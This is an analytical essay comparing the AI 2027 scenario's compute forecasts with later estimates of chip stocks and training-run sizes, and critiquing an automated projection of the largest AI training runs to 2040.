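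Dean's account of 2024 is quite different. Dean estimated that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100s that year, enough to perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Training used 40% of that, or 10^27 FLOP, but the largest pretraining run used only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on 100,000 H100s over four months. Dean thought a larger run was unlikely because OpenAI rented chips from at least three providers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and their data centers probably weren't well enough connected. Dean added in a footnote that OpenAI might be trying to spread its largest runs over two or three data centers.

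By Dean's figures, the largest pretraining run of 2024 took about 30% of that year's training compute. Dean also describes reinforcement learning that used 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Even if all of that reinforcement learning went into the same model, the two would account for only 54% of the year's training chip time.

Applying the 30% to Agent-1 would have reduced its training compute from 4 × 10^27 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-4.5's final run took about 13% of what OpenAI labelled training in 2024, and applying that share to Agent-1 instead would have given 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

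### One continuing model

It is reasonable to treat a company's training as work on one model, because developers increasingly keep training existing models instead of starting again. In its review *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, considers it likely that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all continue the same base model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but outsiders commonly believe it. If this is right, the compute for all three would count toward a single total under the European Commission's rules.

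The assumption fits the later part of the forecast best. Dean expected no large pretraining runs in 2027 and expected at least 90% of training compute to go to post-training the large model from 2026. Agent-3 and Agent-4 would each add 10^28 FLOP to Agent-2's total, so that one model would have used 4 × 10^28 FLOP by December 2027. Post-training of this kind is also easier to spread over distant sites.

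The table's figure for Agent-1 could even be too low under the Commission's method of counting. Dean allocates 20% of the company's compute to synthetic data, separate from the 40% for training. If all of that data were for Agent-1, its total compute would rise by half, to 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

But a model that is continued doesn't necessarily get all the training compute. If GPT-5 was a continuation of GPT-4o, its total training compute was still very likely below GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled that year. OpenAI also needed compute for video models, small models and preparatory runs, and xAI was training seven models at once in April 2026. Dean's budget gives research experiments only 4–6% of the company's compute from 2024 to 2026, so the compute for most of this other work would have to come out of the 40% for training.

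Assuming a contiguity factor of one was more defensible than assuming that all training compute goes into one model. Dean expected pretraining to take half of training compute in 2025, so Agent-1's pretraining would have needed about 324,000 connected H100e for eight months. Microsoft's Atlanta site alone had 370,000 by October 2025. Agent-2's pretraining would take 40% of Agent-2's chips, or about 770,000, slightly more than the 740,000 the Atlanta site reached in June 2026. Individual sites grew so quickly that the spread of chips over several providers, which had limited the run in Dean's account of 2024, soon mattered less.

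### World compute and the leader's share

Dean forecast that there would be 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, though only about 16 million were operating. Dean's figure counts chips produced, so the 20 million sold is the better comparison. By that measure, the forecast was about 10% too low.

The AI 2027 compute forecast overestimated the world's stock of compute at the end of 2024 and underestimated its growth in 2025, and the two errors roughly offset each other. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and forecast 2.1-fold growth in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Most of the excess in Dean's 2024 figure seems to have been in older chips, because Epoch AI's rounded growth rates imply about 5 million H100e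 of new chips that year, the same as Dean's figure.

The growth rate matters more for later years, when a high starting point no longer makes up for slow growth. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate and no chips were retired, the total stock would reach about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 136 million a year later. Both are about a third above Dean's figures of 40 million and 100 million.

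Dean's forecast was less accurate on electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a different scenario, puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, twice Dean's 15 gigawatts for 2025. Dean assumed 1,000 watts for an H100, including its share of the data center, while Epoch AI estimates 1,453 watts for the computing equipment alone. Converting Dean's gigawatts to chips at Epoch AI's wattages would therefore give too few chips.

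Dean's factors put the leader's compute at 18 million × 9% = 1.62 million H100e in late 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of that year is 1.74 million, which is 8.7% of the chips sold or 11% of those operating. Either share gives the same compute when multiplied by the matching total. OpenAI's compute also started lower and grew faster than Dean expected. Dean put it at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figure is 386,000.

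These figures leave out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI thinks those chips might add 25% to OpenAI's total, but OpenAI doesn't control them, so it makes sense to leave them out when estimating a training run.

Dean was less accurate about other companies. The forecast was that xAI would add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but xAI ended the year with about 620,000 in total.

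### The training share and the size of the run

OpenAI labelled about 44% of its 2024 compute spending as training, close to Dean's 40%. There is no such breakdown for 2025, but R&D took between half and two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending that year, depending on the source. If training was 60% of R&D, as in 2024, then training took 30–39% of the total. That would make the forecast between about right and a third too high.

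The closest real counterparts to Agent-1 are Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Spud, the large models of early 2026, for which outsiders assume a run of 437 million H100e-hours. Agent-1's 648,000 chips would supply 3.8 billion H100e-hours in eight months, nearly nine times as many. The number of chips and the duration of the real runs are uncertain, so the forecast could be too high by a factor of 4 to 19.

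The chip time OpenAI had for training in Agent-1's period helps show where the error arose. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to quadruple again in 2026. With steady growth at those rates, the fleet would average about 1.4 million H100e over the eight months. With 30–39% of the fleet used for training, OpenAI had 2.4 to 3.2 billion H100e-hours, and a run of 437 million would use 14–18% of them.

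| Factor for Agent-1 | Dean | Later estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's average compute | 1.62 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e | 1.2 times |
| Training share | 40% | 30–39% | 1.0 to 1.3 times |
| Run concentration and contiguity together | 100% | 14–18% | 6 to 7 times |
| Chip time for the run | 3.8 billion hours | 0.44 billion hours | 9 times |

Nearly all the error comes from the two factors missing from Dean's table. The 14–18% figure is rough because it depends on a guess about the run's hardware and there is no direct evidence that OpenAI did a run of exactly this size. But even if the real run used twice as much chip time, it would have taken only about a third of OpenAI's training compute, close to the 30% in Dean's account of 2024.

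Extending the historical trend would also have given an overestimate. GPT-4.5 probably took about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and finished training around September 2024. Fivefold annual growth from that point gives 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, well above the central estimates for the models of early 2026. The turn to reasoning methods and smaller models was hard to foresee in April 2025.

### Errors that cancel

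The forecast looks more accurate in FLOP than in chip time, which is the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran. Dean counted 16-bit operations at 30% utilization. The estimate for Mythos assumes 40% utilization, and if Anthropic trained it in FP8, the run would be about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Agent-1's 4 × 10^27 is three times that. Faster arithmetic and better utilization would then reduce a ninefold error in chip time to a threefold error in FLOP.

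In Agent-2's row, Dean's forecast of the leader's compute may turn out almost exactly right even if its figures for the world's compute and the leader's share are each off by about a quarter. If the world's stock keeps tripling each year and OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling, the world would average about 48 million H100e from April 2026 to March 2027, and OpenAI would have 5.3 million, or 11%. Dean forecast a world total of 38 million and a leader's share of 14%, which also gives 5.3 million.

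No such offset is apparent for run concentration. If the rest of Agent-2's row is right but one run again takes 14–18% of training compute, that run would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. The earlier rough estimate for GPT-6 is somewhat lower, at 1.5 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^27 in 16-bit operations. A much larger run could still appear before Agent-2's training period ends in March 2027, but it would need several times the concentration of any recent run at a leading developer.

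### What the forecasters have revised

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. It found compute growth mostly on pace, "with the possible exception of growth in the largest training run". Its best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it called its uncertainty extremely wide. Grok 4 doesn't clearly contradict this, because it used only about a third more chip-hours than GPT-4.5.

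In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, dropping the compute predictions for late 2025 because those were now old. They hadn't updated the compute and other input series in their forecasting model since December 2025, and Halstead had since come to expect higher spending on AI infrastructure. They did change the forecasting model to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, because a better algorithm has no effect on an AI model's abilities until the company trains a model with it. They also describe as "increasingly fraught" the idea that one number for training compute determines an AI model's capability.

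According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project now expects world AI compute to grow more slowly than in its 2025 forecast, which implied 435 gigawatts by 2030. An earlier Europe 2031 draft gives the new figure as 300 gigawatts, almost a third lower. The reason is a shortage of chipmaking equipment, especially the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The lower forecast is consistent with Dean's growth rate having been too low for 2025, because the shortage would mostly affect later years.

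In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts for AI capabilities much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who include Dean, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. If the estimates of run size are roughly right, Anthropic made this progress with training runs several times smaller than the scenario's.

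## A projection to 2040 with an explicit contiguity factor

*Allocation Layer* (2026), one of a set of web pages that project AI compute to 2040, includes the two factors missing from Dean's forecast, run concentration and contiguity. An automated analysis pipeline wrote the page in May 2026. Its allocation parameters are unsourced default values that the pipeline labels "medium" confidence, so its results are not evidence about the size of real training runs. The page is still useful here for testing how the budget formula behaves, because it gives a version of the formula in full.

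### The product for 2024

*Project Scope*, which sets out the model's equations, follows the budget formula except that it doesn't narrow the total to one company. Its "run concentration" is therefore the fraction of all frontier developers' combined training compute that goes into one run.

| Factor, base case | 2024 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World compute (FLOP) | 3.97 × 10^28 | 1.84 × 10^30 | 1.65 × 10^31 |
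| Training share | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Frontier developers' share | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Run concentration | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Contiguity factor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 1.39 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 6.9 × 10^28 |

For 2024, the calculation is:

**3.97 × 10^28 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 1.39 × 10^27 FLOP**

That is 37 times the estimate for GPT-4o, the largest recorded release of 2024, and about five times the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained that year. The pipeline didn't calibrate its 2024 values against real models. Its comparison with the historical trend starts the trend at 10^25 FLOP in 2024, about 1/140 of the pipeline's own figure for that year.

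The excess doesn't come from overestimating world compute. *Supply Capacity Model* (2026), produced by the same pipeline, assumes 3.18 million H100e in 2024, which would perform 3.97 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% of their peak BF16 throughput. Epoch AI's growth rates imply an average of about 3.7 million H100e that year, so the model's total is, if anything, a little low.

Together, the next two factors put training at frontier developers at 19.5% of world compute. This figure is hard to check, but it isn't obviously far off. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks had about 38% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If they had the same share in 2024 and each used 44% of its compute for training, as OpenAI did, their training used about 17% of world compute.

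The remaining factor is run concentration. The model's chips supply 27.9 billion chip-hours in 2024, and GPT-4.5 used about 185 million, or 0.66%. That is 3.4% of the model's pool of frontier training compute, compared with 18% for the model's largest run after the contiguity factor is applied. OpenAI's training compute was about a quarter of that pool, and GPT-4.5 used about 13% of OpenAI's training compute. It would be high but conceivable for one developer to put 20% of its training compute into a single run. Applying that 20% to the whole pool, however, means the largest run would have needed more than three-quarters of OpenAI's training compute.

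*Allocation Layer* acknowledges that concentration is its most influential unsourced parameter and that it hasn't defined how many companies count as frontier developers. These are linked because adding companies to the pool should lower the fraction of the pool's compute that any one run takes.

The problem persists in 2026. *Allocation Layer* gives a run of 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP for that year, about ten times the central estimate for the large models of early 2026 and more than twice the higher of the rough estimates for GPT-6.

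### Dividing the same chips twice

*Supply Capacity Model* makes a different error in its world total for 2030. It assumes 118 million H100e that year, based on a median of 100 million from Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling. Epoch AI's figure is for the chips available to one very large training run, after allowing for the split between companies and the chips that serve customers. The model treats that figure as roughly the world's whole stock, then applies its own reductions for serving customers, other developers and other runs.

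From 100 million H100e, Epoch AI estimated that a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP was possible, which is 38 times the model's base case for 2030. The model's total also looks low compared with the 136 million H100e that recent sales growth implies for the end of 2027.

*Supply Capacity Model* gives a total of 1.35 × 10^30 FLOP for 2030, while *Allocation Layer* uses 1.84 × 10^30. The lower total would reduce the 2030 run from 2.4 × 10^28 to 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. This discrepancy is minor compared with the double discount, which lowers the projected run while the high concentration raises it.

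### Does allocation matter more than supply?

The model combines four scenarios for the supply of compute with four for its allocation. The resulting runs for 2040, in units of 10^28 FLOP, are:

| Allocation | Chip shortage | Power and data center shortage | Base supply | Abundant capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training race | 21 | 22 | 53 | 94 |
| Faster AI research | 3.6 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 16 |
| Base allocation | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 12 |
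| Mostly serving customers | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The projection's main finding is that allocation affects the size of the largest run more than supply does. Changing the allocation moves the result by a factor of 27 with base supply, while changing the supply moves it by a factor of 4.4 with base allocation. *Allocation Layer* describes the full spread as about 50-fold, but the highest value in its table is 120 times the lowest.

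The factor of 27 is the product of four ratios between the training-race and customer-service scenarios: 3.5 for the training share, 1.3 for the frontier developers' share, 5 for run concentration and 1.2 for contiguity. Run concentration has the widest range of the four and the least support. If it had varied by a factor of 2 instead of 5, the allocation range would have been a factor of 11 instead of 27.

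The pipeline also used a narrower range for chip supply than Epoch AI did. Epoch AI's 2024 range for chips in 2030 ran from 20 million to 400 million, a factor of 20, but the model's four supply totals for that year differ by a factor of only 3.5. Allocation changes the size of the 2030 run by a factor of 7, which makes it a larger uncertainty than supply in the model. With Epoch AI's full range, supply would have been the larger one. Because the ranking depends on how widely the pipeline varied each input, it is little evidence of which one matters more in reality.

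### A multiplier or a ceiling

The model removes a fixed 5–20% for chips that a developer can't connect. In practice, the loss depends on the size of the planned run. It is zero if the run fits on the developer's largest connected cluster and 80% if the run is five times too large for that cluster. A ceiling captures this better, with the largest run set to the smaller of the intended run and the hardware formula's result for the largest connected cluster.

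To compare the two approaches, let w be the fraction of the world's annual compute that the developer wants to put into the run, d the duration in days, and s the fraction of the world's chips in the largest connected cluster. If utilization is the same everywhere, the run needs a fraction w × 365 ÷ d of the world's chips at once. The contiguity factor is then:

**contiguity factor = s × d ÷ (365 × w), up to a maximum of 1**

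A reasonable illustrative value for s is 3%, because the largest site at the end of 2025 held 470,000 of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation. The largest site and the world total have both been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so their ratio has been fairly stable. The table uses s = 3%, 100-day runs and base supply throughout.

| Case | Share of the world's chips needed | Model's factor | Factor from the ceiling | Run with multiplier (FLOP) | Run with ceiling (FLOP) |
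|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 2024 | 14% | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Base, 2030 | 5.3% | 0.90 | 0.57 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| Base, 2040 | 1.8% | 0.85 | 1 | 6.9 × 10^28 | 8.2 × 10^28 |
| Training race, 2040 | 12% | 0.95 | 0.24 | 5.3 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| Mostly serving customers, 2040 | 0.5% | 0.80 | 1 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^28 |

The model's contiguity factors move in the wrong direction. In the base case, the run takes a shrinking share of the world's chips, which should make it easier to fit on one cluster, but the factor falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Among the 2040 scenarios, the factor is highest for the training race, which needs the largest cluster, and low for the scenario that needs the smallest.

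A ceiling also changes the main finding. Because it limits the training-race run without affecting the small runs, it narrows the allocation range for 2040 from 27-fold to 5.5-fold, which is not much wider than the 4.4-fold range from supply.

The 2024 result with the ceiling is close to the estimate for GPT-4.5, but mostly by luck. The largest site that year belonged to xAI, and OpenAI used more than one cluster. With a realistic concentration, the intended run would have needed only about 2.4% of the world's chips for 100 days, so it would have fitted under the ceiling and needed no contiguity penalty.

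The 3% can also change. Linking two equal sites doubles the ceiling. Doubling the duration does too, up to about nine months, after which longer runs are no longer worthwhile. But most developers don't control the world's largest site.

The training compute a site can supply is comparatively easy to estimate. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the total is 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The ceiling formula gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the site's 370,000 H100e over 100 days at 40% utilization.

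The size of future sites is harder to predict. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to have almost ten times Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed 890,000 H100e at the Wisconsin site for February 2027, about 2.4 times Atlanta's capacity when Lee wrote. It listed no later expansion.

### How long a share can keep rising

A run's size is world compute multiplied by the run's share of it, so their growth rates multiply as well:

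**growth of the largest run = growth of world compute × growth of the run's share**

In the model's base case, world compute grows 46-fold from 2024 to 2030, while the largest run grows 17-fold because its share of world compute falls from 3.5% to 1.3%. The share falls further to 0.42% by 2040. For the largest run to grow faster than world compute, its developer must increase at least one of three fractions, none of which can exceed one: its share of the world's chips, the share of its compute used for training, and the share of that training compute used in a single run.

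Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it was under way. Capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year and frontier training compute 4- to 5-fold. If both kept growing, with training compute at 4.5-fold a year and runs staying the same length, one run's share of capacity would nearly double each year and reach 100% in about five and a half years. The trend would have to slow well before then, because the world also needs chips for other uses.

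In May 2026, Epoch AI published a similar calculation for companies instead of runs. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year.

| Years from the start | Combined share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
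| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

Epoch AI rounds the last value to about 80%. The two companies would reach 100% about seven months later, and their combined compute could then grow no faster than the world's. If each put a constant fraction of its compute into its largest run, those runs would then grow 3-fold a year instead of 4-fold.

The need for a connected cluster could limit training runs sooner. Suppose each company begins with 10% of world compute and puts 4% of its annual compute into its largest run, about the share the hardware estimate implies for Anthropic's run of early 2026. Each company's largest run then takes 0.4% of the world's annual compute. After five years, each company has 42% of the total and its largest run takes 1.7%. To finish in 100 days, that run would need 6% of the world's chips, twice what the largest site would hold if its share stayed at 3%. The developer would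 have to link sites or train for about 200 days.

The companies could avoid the slowdown if the world built chips faster. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4-fold growth after the companies run out of room to expand would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. But its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which looks at Anthropic's expansion, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

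The evidence so far conflicts with the model's assumption that frontier developers' share of compute falls. OpenAI's compute, and probably Anthropic's, grew faster than the world's total in 2025. The largest run's share could still fall, as the model projects, but only if run concentration drops fast enough to outweigh the companies' growing share of chips.

### The largest run in 2030

Epoch AI extends the historical trend in training compute to 2030 and gets 10^29 FLOP. Its report describes this as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, which implies that those models used about 10^26 FLOP. The later estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 1,000 times that would be 5 × 10^29.

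*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects the size of the leading AI supercomputer rather than the largest training run. If its trend continues, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's $3 billion cluster from early 2025 could perform 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Scaling that up to $200 billion, with computation per dollar improving 1.35-fold a year, gives about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in the same number of days.

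A third approach keeps the largest run's share of world compute constant. The hardware estimate for the large models of early 2026 was 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Four years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would give 3.5 × 10^28 by early 2030, and growth at 3.3-fold would give 1.1 × 10^29.

| Projection for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *Allocation Layer*, base case | 2.4 × 10^28 | Unsourced shares |
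| *Allocation Layer*, all scenarios | 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^29 | Unsourced shares |
| Constant share of world compute | 3.5 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^29 | Supply grows 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 10^29 | The historical trend continues |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, converted to FLOP | 1.3 × 10^29 | One $200 billion cluster for 100 days |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 9 × 10^29 (10^29 to 5 × 10^30) | Chip production is the only limit |

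The last row is an upper limit on what chip production would allow, so it doesn't conflict with the lower projections. The model's base case has the lowest central value, though not by much, and its errors partly cancel. It starts about five times too high in 2024 and then grows too slowly, at only 1.6-fold a year. Compute would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year from the GPT-4.5 estimate to reach the same 2030 value.

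Number format could account for some of the remaining differences. The commentator who estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the AI models of early 2026 also expects about 10^29 FLOP for an AI model in 2030. That estimate assumes training in FP8 on Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. The same chips running for the same time in BF16 would perform about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, almost exactly the projection model's base case.

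A run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 29 million connected H100e for 100 days at 40% utilization in BF16. The largest site that Epoch AI projects for January 2028 has 3.7 million, enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Two more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would bring the largest site to about 40 million, but with today's GB200 chips it would draw over 30 gigawatts. A single site could therefore host the projected 10^29 FLOP runs only with much more efficient chips. Both *AI in 2030* and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predict that developers will spread training over several sites to reduce the power needed at each one.

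There is much less to compare the model with beyond 2030. In its base case, the largest run grows only 11% a year from 2030 to 2040. *Slowdown After 2028* also projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If the current rate is fivefold a year, that means growth of 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. Starting from 10^29 FLOP in 2030, the largest run would reach 6 × 10^30 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP in 2040, at least 80 times the model's base case. The upper end exceeds the model's projection of the world's total compute that year.
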